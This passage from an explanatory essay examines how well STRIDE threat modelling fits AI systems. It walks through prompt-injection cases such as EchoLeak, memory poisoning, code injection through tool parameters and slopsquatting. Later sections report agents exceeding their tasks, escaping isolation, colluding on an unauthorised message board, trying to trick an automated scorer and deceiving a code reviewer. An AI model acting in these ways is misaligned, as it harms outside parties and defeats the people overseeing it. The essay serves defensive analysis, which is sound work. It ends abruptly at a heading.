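Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished the patch in May 2025. Copilot runs on Microsoft's servers, and TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports that customers did not have to do anything to get the fix. Microsoft told the researchers that the flaw had not affected any customers. The public vulnerability record does not explain the fix. If Microsoft did what Willison says vendors usually do, it blocked the route by which data left, and a similar email might still influence the model. STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists another information-disclosure flaw in Copilot from October 2025 with the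 same severity score, but the descriptions are too brief to tell whether the two flaws were related.

*EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral) describes the attack as the first real-world exploit of its kind that needed no click in a production system. Willison (2025) was less impressed and called it an extended variant of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Both descriptions seem fair, since removing the need for a click made the attack much more practical, but it still required the same three capabilities as earlier attacks.

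### How the public record classified it

In GCVE's copy of the public record, *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), Microsoft titles the flaw "M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability" and describes it as "Ai command injection". Information disclosure is a STRIDE category and refers to the flaw's effect, while the description refers to the technique.

A CVE record also gives the flaw's class in the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a catalogue of underlying weaknesses in software and hardware. The change history in OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) shows that the class was first CWE-77, command injection. On 20 February 2026, it changed to CWE-74, which covers injection more generally.

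The catalogue had contained a specific class for prompt injection, CWE-1427, since November 2024. Microsoft had some reason not to use it, because the official entry, MITRE's *CWE-1427*, advises that another class might be needed if the root cause is the use of third-party text the application should not have trusted, "as may occur with indirect prompt injection". Other records do use the class. GCVE's *CWE-1427* includes a flaw in GitLab, a software development platform, that let an attacker use prompt injection to extract a private issue. GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration* lists a flaw in the coding environment Eclipse Theia under both CWE-1427 and a class for functionality from an untrusted source. Opening a malicious repository in Theia could replace the AI's system instructions, and data could then leak through images. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* shows only 29 vulnerabilities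 under CWE-1427, so anyone who counts prompt injections by that class will miss many, including EchoLeak.

Microsoft rated EchoLeak's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5. Both recorded a high loss of confidentiality, but Microsoft also recorded a small loss of integrity and a "changed" scope. A changed scope means the damage extended beyond the security authority of the flawed component, so the disagreement is partly about whether the attack crossed a trust boundary.

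### The effect, the misused authority and the cause

EchoLeak fits easily into two STRIDE categories. It is information disclosure because the data reached someone with no right to see it, and elevation of privilege because an outsider gained the power to search an employee's mailbox through Copilot. Analysts may choose either, depending on whether they focus on what the company lost or on whose authority the attacker used.

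Neither category explains why the model followed the instructions in the email. STRIDE isn't meant to explain this, because its categories are for threats and the cause is a vulnerability, which belongs in a catalogue of weaknesses. EchoLeak's change of class suggests that people have not yet agreed on how such a catalogue should describe it.

The omission matters when a team uses the label to choose a defence. The usual controls for information disclosure are access checks and encryption. The staff assistant passes the access check, and encrypting its outgoing mail would protect the quotations from everyone except the supplier. A team that thinks the category also covers where data may go, not only who may open it, would add restrictions on recipients and external links, and these do help.

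Elevation of privilege is again the more useful label, because it leads a team to give each part of a system only the access it needs (least privilege). But the team can easily base that limit on the wrong person's permissions. TechRepublic says Microsoft built Copilot to follow strict permission models, so it should have had access only to what the employee could reach. But the instructions came from an outsider, who was not entitled to any of that access.

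A filter for injected instructions would address the cause more directly, but Microsoft's filter missed the EchoLeak email. Vendors typically claim that their filters catch about 95% of attacks, a rate Willison calls "very much a failing grade" in web security.

### Checking parts and following paths

STRIDE per element can miss this kind of theft even if the analyst answers every question correctly. For the staff assistant, she asks whether someone could alter the incoming mail, whether an outsider could open the document store and whether anyone could read the outgoing mail in transit. She adds signatures, access checks and encryption. These questions don't cover whether a sentence in the incoming mail could cause the assistant to email out a document.

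The STRIDE question about elevation of privilege at the model comes closest to identifying the data theft. An analyst who already knows about prompt injection will probably think of the theft when answering it, but others may consider only whether an intruder could take over the server that runs the model.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) recommends tracing the path from untrusted context to a requested action, then finding an independent boundary that limits the action's effect. It recommends using this method alongside STRIDE and other frameworks. It suggests starting with separate components because they are easier to model than a broad system. But it also tells teams to test capabilities in combination, since access to sensitive data and the ability to send messages externally together create a path for disclosure.

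This approach has some theoretical support. Rajani, Garg and Rezk's *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks* gives what they call the first formal definition of a program's freedom from confused deputy attacks. They relate it to information-flow integrity, which concerns whether untrusted input can influence something that should depend only on trusted input. An analyst cannot establish that by examining one component, because it depends on what connects the input to the result.

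Tracing the paths by which data could be extracted takes more work as a system grows. In the staff assistant, hostile text can enter through mail, shared documents or memory. Private material is held in the same three places, and data can leave in a sent message or through a link or image in an answer. That makes 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 possible paths. A web-browsing tool adds one way in and one way out, which doubles the total to 4 × 3 × 3 = 36. On the STRIDE chart, the same tool adds one outside party and one data flow, which raises the number of questions only from 40 to 45.

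As a shortcut, a team can use Willison's three capabilities to list the ways untrusted content can reach the agent, the private data the agent can access, and the ways it can send data out. If every list has at least one entry, the team should assume that an extraction path exists. It needs to trace individual paths only when deciding where to block them.

### The model as a threat actor

*Analyzing AI Application Threat Models* (nccdavid, 2024), from the security company NCC Group, proposes a more drastic change to the analysis, in which architects treat language models themselves as potential threat actors, especially where the models handle untrusted data. Architects would then deny a model access to anything they would not give an attacker, and would put the controls in the ordinary code around the model rather than rely on the model to police itself.

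The proposal is a design assumption, not a claim that the model has bad intentions. It also covers an agent that exceeds its task even when there is no attacker. For the staff assistant, the analyst no longer has to estimate how likely the model is to obey the supplier. She instead considers the most harmful action the model could request through its tools, which is mailing any document to anyone.

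The analyst should keep the model as a process in the diagram and draw a trust boundary around it, even if the company runs the model on its own servers. Redrawing it as an outside party would remove four of the six STRIDE threat categories from her analysis of the model, including information disclosure and elevation of privilege.

The recommended controls are mostly those for elevation of privilege: restricted access, isolation and checks on the model's requests. Limiting the model according to the end user's access rights, as nccdavid advises, is too weak for this attack, because the user in EchoLeak was authorized to access the data.

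A stronger design in the same paper uses two models. One takes requests from the user and can call tools. The other reads untrusted text and has no access to confidential data or to functions that change anything. The first model leaves a placeholder in its answer, and ordinary code fills it with the second model's output, so the model with the tools never reads the untrusted text.

For the staff assistant, the second model could summarise the supplier's email safely, at least as far as theft is concerned. But the employee also wants the amount checked against the purchase order, and the first model has no access to that amount. The developers could require the second model to return the invoice total as a number and use ordinary code to compare it with the order. That would solve this case, but they would need to build something similar for every other kind of comparison, and much of an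 assistant's appeal is that nobody has to program each task in advance. nccdavid accepts that complete isolation limits a model's usefulness and does not expect the pattern to last.

### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns Willison's warning into a design rule. Until somebody can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent should have no more than two of three properties in one session. The three properties are processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and being able to change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person's approval.

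Meta's rule is broader than Willison's because it includes "change state". Hardy's compiler took file names from any user, had access to the billing records and could overwrite them, so it had all three of Meta's properties. It did not have all three of Willison's, because no data left the company.

The staff assistant could meet the rule in any of three ways, each of which resembles controls that STRIDE users already know.

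| Property restricted | Change to the staff assistant | Familiar controls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrustworthy inputs | It reads mail and documents only from approved authors | Authentication, against spoofing, and provenance checks, against tampering | It can't help with mail from strangers, and a dishonest approved supplier gets through |
| Access to private data | It reads the email in front of it but no company documents or memory | Least privilege, against elevation of privilege | It can't check the invoice |
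| External effects | The employee approves each outgoing message, and answers contain no external links or images | Authorization, against elevation of privilege, and limits on where data goes, against information disclosure | It interrupts the employee, who may approve without reading |

For this company, restricting external effects would probably limit the assistant's usefulness the least, because it could still compare the invoice with the purchase order. OpenAI advises showing whoever approves an action the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. A request to send twelve competitors' quotations to the supplier's address is much easier to refuse than a general request for permission to use email.

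A team can also misjudge which properties its agent has. EchoLeak showed that Copilot communicated externally, though Microsoft's designers could reasonably have concluded that it did not, since it was open only to employees and removed external links. The limit to one session causes a similar problem. Meta treats a fresh context as a new start, but the assistant's memory can bring an outsider's text back into it.

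Meta admits that some popular uses will not fit the rule, such as agents that work in the background, where a person's approval is disruptive or ineffective. Under the rule, an agent can change configuration partway through a session. For example, it could search the web first and then lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems. The staff assistant could work this way if it drafted its replies and left the employee to send them. She would have to send even routine acknowledgements herself, and OpenAI warns that controls that hinder legitimate work can push people towards tools that nobody oversees.

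## Output manipulation and the abuse of outputs downstream

Output manipulation means steering what a model produces so as to harm a person or program that relies on it. Suppose the company lets the staff assistant draft replies, but only the employee can send them. The printer supplier can no longer get his competitors' quotations by email. He can still profit if the assistant's output describes his inflated March invoice as correct, because the employee will probably pay it.

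The definition concerns the victim, not the attacker's method. The supplier could get his false answer by hiding an instruction in an email or by planting a false contract summary in the shared folder, and blocking one route leaves the other open. A team should therefore also ask who or what acts on each output. A program may execute or display it, and a person or another agent may base a decision on it. An attacker can also exploit a mistake the model makes on its own.

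### Output that a program executes

Microsoft (2026) built a hotel finder to demonstrate a flaw in Semantic Kernel, its open-source framework for building agents. When a user asked for hotels in Paris, the model called a search tool with the value "Paris". The framework pasted that value into a line of Python code and ran it. A hostile prompt could make the model supply a value that closed the quotation marks early and continued with the attacker's code. The researchers used a single prompt to start the calculator program on the computer that ran the agent, and an attacker could have started a harmful program the same way.

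The framework's developers had anticipated the danger and blocked a list of names, but the researchers found a way to run commands without using any of them. The fix instead permits only a short list of safe operations. The researchers also found that the framework accidentally gave the model access to a function for copying files out of an isolated environment, with no limit on where it could save them. Microsoft has fixed both flaws.

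In both cases the framework trusted a value because it came from the application's own model, but text from an outsider in the model's context can determine that value. MITRE's *CWE-1426*, a catalogue entry on failing to validate a model's output, compares such flaws to second-order SQL injection, in which a program stores a visitor's hostile text and another part of the program later pastes it into a command. Microsoft's rule is to treat any tool parameter the model can influence as if an attacker controlled it.

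OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* advises developers to treat the model as they would any other user. Unchecked output can do damage when it is passed into system commands, database queries, file paths, email templates or web pages. The defences are mostly old ones, such as parameterised queries for databases and output encoding, which rewrites special characters so that a browser displays a script as text instead of running it. Both work whatever the attacker has persuaded the model to write.

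However, they need a slot for the value. If the application lets the model write the whole query, there is no such slot, and a user who asks it to delete every table may get a valid query that does so. The developers then have to restrict what the database account can do. Agents that run system commands pose the same problem. Cullen (2026), in an advisory on the agent framework MS-Agent, recommends running such agents in a sandbox or with minimal permissions, and replacing lists of forbidden commands with lists of permitted ones.

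STRIDE handles this threat well. The 1999 memo already lists running untrusted data as native code under elevation of privilege. Another analyst might classify a deleted table as tampering, but both analysts would validate the output, so the disagreement matters little. MITRE discourages using its AI-specific entry to classify real vulnerabilities and points to older entries, such as those for code injection and output encoding. GCVE's *Improper Validation of Generative AI Output* lists only three vulnerabilities under the AI-specific entry.

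Whether an analyst finds the threat depends on where she draws the trust boundary in her diagram. If the model is inside the company's trust boundary, she will ask whether somebody could alter its output on the way to the application, and may correctly answer no. If she draws a boundary around the model itself, its output crosses that boundary, and she has a reason to ask what the application would do with malicious output.

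### Output that a person or agent acts on

Suppose an agent approves staff expenses, and an employee hides an instruction in the receipt for a private dinner. The agent returns "approved". The application can check that the answer is one of the two words it accepts, but this wrong answer passes. Encoding doesn't help either, because the output is well formed.

The "Summarize with AI" buttons that try to plant an entry about a company in an assistant's memory are the best-documented attempt to manipulate people's decisions this way. Microsoft found them in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance, and one of the companies using them was a security vendor. The most aggressive of the buttons' prompts planted whole passages of marketing copy. In Microsoft's hypothetical example, a finance director clicks such a button on a blog post. Weeks later she asks her assistant to compare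 cloud providers. It strongly recommends the provider that planted the entry, and her company signs a contract with that provider worth millions.

Microsoft compares the practice to manipulating search rankings and to adware, which keeps showing people advertisements they never agreed to. But a search page shows rival results next to each other, whereas an assistant may recommend one provider and leave out the rest. The director has probably forgotten the button, and the answer may not remind her of it. Microsoft suggests that users ask the assistant to explain a suspicious recommendation and give references. That may expose the planted entry, but the explanation comes from the same poisoned context and may repeat the marketing copy. Deleting the entry and asking the original question again several times would be a better test.

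Tampering is the obvious STRIDE category when the attacker has changed the assistant's memory. It is much less obvious when the assistant summarises a web page full of false claims, because the page's owner is allowed to write what he likes there. He has changed what the reader believes, not any data or code.

The argument for classifying this as spoofing is decent but has two problems. The director thinks she is reading the assistant's own comparison of providers when she is reading one provider's advertisement, and Shostack's definition covers impersonating something as well as someone. But the assistant did write the recommendation, so authenticating it would only confirm that the bad advice came from the assistant. The argument also fails if the assistant openly cites the provider's page and the page is false.

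Bad advice that changes only what somebody believes seems to fit no STRIDE category. A salesman who lies to a director over the telephone about his product may be committing fraud, but few engineers would include him in a threat model of the telephone system. Similarly, an AI assistant can work exactly as its developers intended when it summarises a page and still leave its user worse off.

The expense claim differs because approving it requires authority. The employee is not allowed to approve his own dinner, but the hidden instruction lets him do so through the agent, which is elevation of privilege. Classifying it this way points to effective controls, such as limiting what the agent may approve alone and requiring a second approver above that limit. For advice, the useful measures are showing sources and checking claims against independent evidence, which no STRIDE category suggests.

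An analyst who follows the chart may miss the threat to the employee who reads the output. Because she is an outside party, the chart covers whether someone could pose as her and whether she could deny what she did, but not whether the application could mislead her.

### Package names that models invent

Programmers often install packages, which are ready-made pieces of code, from public registries such as PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Anyone can publish there, and installing a package can run its author's code. Models that write programs sometimes suggest packages that don't exist. If nobody has registered the name, the installation fails. But if an attacker has registered it, they can run code on the computer of anyone who installs the package, an attack that security researchers call slopsquatting.

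The attacker changes what the name in the model's answer refers to but leaves the answer itself unchanged, so strictly speaking this isn't output manipulation. He never contacts the victim and needs only the model access any customer has.

The main study of these names is *We Have a Package for You!* by Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024). They gave 16 models programming tasks based on Stack Overflow questions and descriptions of popular packages, and collected 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. They identified the packages the code needed by looking for installation commands and by asking the model that had written it, then compared the names with the registries' lists from January 2024.

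Of the 2.23 million packages in the models' output, 440,445 (19.7%) did not exist. The average rate of nonexistent packages was 5.2% for OpenAI's commercial models and 21.7% for the open-source models. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, 3.59%. These are minimum figures, because a name that an attacker had already registered would have counted as real.

The attack is practical because models often repeat the same mistake. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. The same name came back every time in 43% of cases and never in 39%. An attacker can therefore run likely questions through a model and keep the names that recur.

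*The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) tested five newer models on the same tasks, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Developers have since released stronger models. Across 199,840 responses, each model invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of its package references. The one open-weight model, DeepSeek V3.2, did about as well as the commercial models. Churilov has withdrawn the higher rates reported in earlier versions of the paper, which had counted some correct code as mistakes.

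Those rates are close to the commercial models' rates in 2024, but the comparison is rough. Churilov took package names from installation commands and the code, and did not ask the models what the code needed. The tasks had also been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

All five models invented the same 104 package names. An attacker who registers one of these could reach customers of four developers, although the registries' rules block some of the names. Within roughly six months, packages appeared under only 25 of 2,282 invented names (about 1%). At least one of those packages contained malware, while others may belong to researchers who wanted to keep attackers from using the names. The models also suggested at least 23 names under which the registries had once hosted malware.

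Once a model has invented a package name, people can spread it by copying files. Eriksen's *Agent Skills Are Spreading Hallucinated npx Commands* describes a case from January 2026. A model had apparently blended two real tools, jscodeshift and react-codemod, into "react-codeshift", and the name had entered a set of skill files, which are written instructions that agents load for particular tasks. People copied the files until 237 code repositories contained instructions for agents to install the package, which nobody had published. Eriksen, who works for the security vendor Aikido, registered it as a harmless placeholder. After the usual burst of automated downloads on the first day, it was still downloaded one to four times a day. He attributes these downloads to agents following the instructions. That is plausible, but download counts don't identify who downloaded the package.

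Models invent the names of skills too. *Skills That Don't Exist* (2026) estimates that an attacker who registered the 500 most useful names would cover 57% of the invented recommendations in one of its experiments. *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (2026) reports that models gave the wrong owner for 92% of recently popular code repositories when given only the project's name.

The result of this attack fits easily into STRIDE. The attacker's code runs with the programmer's permissions, which is elevation of privilege, and it may alter the product she is building, which is tampering. The deception is harder to classify. Spoofing means impersonating something, and an invented package has no original to impersonate, though the term reasonably describes the 54 of the 104 shared names that differ by a single character from a real package's name.

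A team that classifies the attack as spoofing may choose the wrong defence. Authentication succeeds at every step, because the programmer's computer is connected to the real PyPI and the package comes from the account that owns the name. Checking that the package exists works only until the attacker registers it. A list of reviewed packages would stop the attack, but it would delay programmers who need a new one.

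The chart is also unlikely to lead an analyst to slopsquatting. If the diagram shows a coding assistant and a public registry, she will ask whether anyone could impersonate the registry or alter a download. To find slopsquatting, she has to ask what happens when the model makes a mistake that someone else can predict.

### Repudiation and records of a model's decisions

Suppose the employee pays the inflated invoice, and the company wants to know how it happened. She says the assistant told her the amount was right. The supplier says he only sent an email. The company's log shows that she asked a question and approved a payment, which is accurate but makes the mistake look like hers alone.

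The usual defence against repudiation is a log that proves who did what. For the staff assistant, that log needs to cover what the model received as well as what people did.

| What to record | What an investigator can learn |
|---|---|
| The full context for each response, with the source of every passage | Whether the supplier's words reached the model, and by which route |
| Every change to the assistant's memory | Whether an earlier session planted something |
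| The model version that answered, and its settings | Which model to test, and how random its choices were |
| The output and every tool call, with its arguments | What the model requested and what the application did |
| What the employee saw when she approved | Whether she could have noticed the problem |

A company that logs only the model name it requested may not know which model answered. Churilov requested a model from DeepSeek under a general name that nominally meant V3.2, but data returned with the responses identified the model as deepseek-v4-flash.

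An exact replay of the recorded context may give a different output, because the application normally picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. If the false answer about the invoice had a 1% chance of appearing, an investigator could run the same context 100 times and still have a 37% chance ($0.99^{100}$) of never seeing it, so failing to reproduce the answer doesn't prove the supplier innocent. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated prompts that had produced invented names, 39% of those names did not return in ten attempts.

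A successful replay does not prove that his email caused the false answer either, because the model might have made the same mistake without it. As with the hotel's request, the investigator can run the context many times with and without the suspicious sentence and compare how often the false answer appears. Asking the model why it gave the answer is a poor substitute, because the same sentence may also influence its explanation.

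Microsoft recommends that companies that ran the vulnerable version of Semantic Kernel search the computer's ordinary logs for unexpected programs and network connections that the agent started. Those logs could show that the agent ran an attacker's program, but without the context nobody could tell whose text had caused it.

A complete record puts confidential mail, documents and questions in one more data store that could leak. For this reason, OWASP advises keeping as little of a model's input as possible, for as short a time as possible. A company can compromise by keeping full contexts only for consequential actions, such as payments and outgoing mail, and deleting them after a fixed period. It would then have less evidence about a planted memory that took effect months later, or about bad advice that an employee acted on outside the application.

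STRIDE's repudiation category covers all of this, and analysts are likely to agree that it does. The chart also lists repudiation as a threat to every process, including the model. However, an analyst can address this threat with a log of users and actions. That log would satisfy an auditor of conventional software, but the company would still be unable to explain the payment.

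## Harmful behaviour with no attacker

Suppose the employee asks the staff assistant to send the March purchase order to the printer supplier. The company deals with two firms with nearly identical names, and the assistant sends the order to the wrong one. Confidential prices have reached someone with no right to see them, although nobody hid an instruction or planted a false document. Engineers disagree about whether a mistake like this belongs in a threat model.

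### Whether a threat needs an adversary

STRIDE's inventors did not require a threat to have an attacker, but others do. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) classes deliberate acts by malicious people as security problems and accidental behaviour as a safety problem. If a user relies on wrong medical advice that a model gave because of gaps in its training data, that is a safety problem.

*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) distinguishes security, which protects a system from its environment, from safety, which protects the environment from the system. Khlaaf therefore considers threat modelling the wrong tool for harms that a model causes. Khlaaf recommends that engineers instead look for hazards, meaning conditions that can lead to harm, and rate the severity and probability of each one under the conditions the system was designed for.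 A threat model can contribute to this analysis, because a threat is one type of hazard.

Limiting a threat model to deliberate acts gives the team a clear scope and a set of established controls, and lets it reason about what an attacker would want. The evidence for accidents and attacks also differs. If the assistant picks the wrong supplier once in 10,000 messages, the team can measure that rate and expect something similar next month. It can't do the same for attacks, because an attacker chooses when to strike and keeps trying.

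The case for including accidents is that they involve the same harm and the same component as attacks, and often the same control. A team that considers only attacks will undervalue such a control. For example, the employee who checks the recipient before approving a message can stop the purchase order from going to the wrong firm, whether the cause was an injected sentence or a similar name.

The cause isn't always obvious, either. Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed on 18 November 2026, in which an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient but never ran them. OpenAI was uncertain of the cause, but thought the behaviour might come from training meant to help models resist prompt injection. Most investigators would suspect prompt injection itself.

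A team can accept both arguments by keeping one list of threats and estimating the likelihood of accidents and attacks separately.

### Over-reliance and one-in-a-million errors

Microsoft's 2026 guidance covers "accidental misuse" as well as attacks. Users may treat a model's output as expert judgement, or use the system for something it wasn't designed to do. They may also accept a wrong answer. Microsoft calls this overreliance and attributes it mainly to designs that make errors hard to spot.

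For example, the assistant might misread the total on the March invoice and report that it matches the purchase order, and the employee might pay it. No STRIDE category covers this, for the same reason that none covers bad advice. PHANTOM-B, a proposed alternative to STRIDE, has entries for hallucination and over-reliance. Microsoft recommends signalling uncertainty in systems that support high-impact decisions. With an invoice, showing the two totals side by side would probably help more, because the model may assign high confidence to a wrong answer.

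Microsoft also changes how teams rank threats. They have usually multiplied impact by likelihood, which Microsoft says does not work at a massive scale. Suppose a product handles two billion interactions a day and one in a million goes badly wrong:

$$2 \times 10^{9} \times 10^{-6} = 2{,}000 \text{ failures a day}$$

That is 730,000 a year. Microsoft therefore wants threats prioritised by impact, with likelihood determining the response. Rare but severe failures may go to human reviewers, while frequent ones need automated controls.

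Multiplying still works if the team uses the number of failures per day instead of the likelihood per interaction. A team that used 2,000 failures a day would not dismiss the threat. The daily count also matters when choosing a response. If each failure took ten minutes to review, 2,000 a day would keep about 42 people busy full time, so a failure that is rare per interaction may still be too frequent for human review.

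A better reason to rank by impact is that nobody can measure such small probabilities well. If a team runs $n$ independent tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a failure rate above one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure, all representative of real use.

Rare failures are less urgent when a system is used less. If the staff assistant handles 2,000 interactions a day, a one-in-a-million failure occurs about once every 500 days. The company could reasonably deal with more frequent problems first, unless a single such failure would ruin it.

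### Agents that exceed their task

An agent can also cause trouble by doing more than its user asked. In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a user who asks which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes suggestions but also archives several threads and deletes a few messages. She loses nothing of value, but Zhang and colleagues still count this as a failure because, in the law of agency, someone who acts for another person must stay within the authority that person gave.

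Researchers built 286 test tasks from 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. Each task specified the user's instruction, what would count as completing it and which actions were out of bounds, but the test environment did not block those actions. Across 6,864 runs with four models, agents overstepped in 19.2%, and the rate ranged from 10.5% to 26.6% depending on the model, its settings and the software running it. Increasing the models' reasoning effort made almost no difference overall.

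In 87 matched pairs of tasks, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs when the task contained a malicious injection, and in 23.5% when it contained only the kind of pressure that arises in everyday work. A team that tested only for attacks would therefore miss a common failure. But the attacks were written in advance, and an attacker who adapted to the model might well have succeeded more often.

Zhang and colleagues tested agents on tasks that recreate situations in which agents had already gone wrong, so they go too far in concluding that a user who delegates five tasks can expect an agent to overstep in one of them. Mascellino (2026), in *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*, reports the headline figure from a survey by the analyst firm EMA. That figure is no better guide to how often agents overstep in ordinary use, because a company could count anything from a stray edit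 to a serious breach.

Agents overstepped in 14.0% of the runs where they consulted the user before finishing, compared with 21.6% of the other runs. Asking may have prevented some of the failures, or the agents may have asked more often in runs where they were already being careful. The simulated user also refused every out-of-bounds proposal, whereas a busy employee might approve some.

### The Hugging Face incident

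The best-documented case of agents overstepping on a large scale took place in July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models under reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the controls that isolated them from the internet, then broke into parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

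*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports on six days of work at OpenAI's offices. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked separately had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

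No human told them to do this. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and they were trying to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. OpenAI says the test's 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had solved before the incident. Those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. The agents had also misunderstood the scorer, so the attack did not improve their scores.

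Wijk and colleagues read the reasoning that the agents wrote as they worked, and concluded that agents recognised the attack as out of scope and unethical but joined anyway. The agents expected the group's research into cheating to be useful, and tended to help their peers. These findings contradict an earlier report by Fortune (2026), published in July, that the AI "didn't know it was hacking".

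OpenAI also found that agents did not always distrust goals that other agents passed on. One agent stopped after reasoning that it should not harm outside systems, and another then posted a message telling it to go ahead, with a six-minute deadline. The second agent had no authority to give that instruction. If the first agent obeyed, this was instruction hijacking, even though no human attacker wrote the message.

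### Nineteen actions in ten test runs

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem later that month. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and deceive the reviewer, who rejected the code. AISI found no resulting real-world harm.

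Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor basis for comparing the models because one agent took most of the actions in a sustained effort, and later agents used material it had left behind.

AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against hacking, so the agents did not have to escape from anything. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise within the permitted scope. Faulty prompts don't fully explain the behaviour, since other agents exceeded the scope with correct instructions. AISI could not yet determine how far the agents treated the situation as fictional.

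Hindustan Times has since reported four more incidents, which Anthropic disclosed between July and September. In one, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to target a fictional company but got into a real one with a similar name, took users' data and deleted records. This resembles the staff assistant's mistake with the two suppliers, but the consequences were far worse. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* describes OpenAI agents that reportedly made over 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki. OpenAI had not disclosed the incident because the company considered it similar to those it had already shared.

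Nobody has a reliable count of these incidents. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* (2026) reports that the company Manifold Security found 59 public incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, fewer than a quarter of which came with a full account of the root cause. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks loss-of-control incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August 2026, or about 340 in total, so the two must be counting quite different things.

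### Elevation of privilege by the system's own component

For Hugging Face, this was an ordinary intrusion. Outsiders gained unauthorized access, which is elevation of privilege, and obtained some private data, which is information disclosure. Its analysts need no new category, because STRIDE also covers intruders that aren't human.

In OpenAI's own diagram, however, the agents are processes inside the system. Elevation of privilege still describes the effect, because the agents gained capabilities nobody had authorised. But an analyst using this category normally looks for someone seeking more access. Even a confused deputy has an outsider misdirecting it, whereas OpenAI's agents were pursuing a task OpenAI had given them.

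The label fits less well when an agent tidies an inbox without permission. The agent's account could already delete mail, so it gained no new technical access. It exceeded its authorization only if that authorization was limited by what the user meant by her request. This reading is sensible, but an ordinary access check cannot enforce it because the limit exists only in the wording of the request.

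An analyst using STRIDE's questions is also unlikely to find this threat. If she treats the model as a threat actor, as nccdavid proposes, she will consider the worst action it could take, but perhaps not what might prompt that action. Given both incidents, she could also ask what the agent will do when it can't complete its task. AISI now plans to check that agents can solve its exercises by the intended route. The company could give the staff assistant an invoice with no matching purchase order, then see whether it reports the problem or searches unrelated folders.

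Elevation of privilege is more useful for choosing controls. In its technical report, OpenAI (2026) plans tighter network and access protections, confined execution and better monitoring, which can limit the damage whatever the agent's reason for acting. It also plans to monitor the models' written reasoning and speed up alignment training, which aims to make models behave as their developers intend. No STRIDE category would lead an analyst to that training. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, the company concluded that the breach was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

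### The agent as an insider

An agent that exceeds its task resembles an insider threat, such as an employee who misuses legitimate access. The six STRIDE categories in the 1999 memo exclude administrators who do this, but companies have long had other measures against insiders, and some companies now apply them to agents. Business Standard's *US banks tighten AI-agent controls after models bypass safety safeguards* (2026) quotes a source saying that banks are treating agents "more like employees", with defined credentials, permissions and limits. Banks also need to record which systems an agent used, what it did and whether a person approved it.

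The comparison with employees works well for access but less well for motives. Companies deter employees with the threat of dismissal or prosecution, but an agent has no job or liberty to lose. In ITPro's *After recent hacks, enterprises need to gain control of their own AI*, Paul Cragg of the security company NormCyber also says an agent "doesn't reliably understand the boundaries a human employee would take for granted". Clearer instructions might help, but not always, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face often recognised the boundary and crossed it anyway.

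Companies also require two people to approve a large payment, because two employees are less likely to be dishonest than one. Two copies of the same model offer much less protection, since whatever makes one misbehave may well affect the other. Of the 533 agents active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined in. If the staff assistant proposes a payment, the second approver should be a person, or at least ordinary code with a fixed limit.

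An agent is in one respect easier to vet than an employee. A company can put it through thousands of trial runs, more than a job applicant would accept, before giving it access to anything valuable. Those runs are less informative if the agent behaves differently when it classifies a situation as a test.

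## Proposals to keep, extend or replace STRIDE

Engineers have responded to STRIDE's difficulties with AI in five ways. Some keep its six categories and change only how teams apply them. Others redefine the categories, add new ones, or organise threats by the part of the system they affect. Adam Shostack keeps STRIDE for the whole system and adds a separate list for the language model. None of the publications that introduced these proposals tested whether analysts find more threats with them than with STRIDE, so the case for each rests mostly on its definitions.

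### Keeping the six categories

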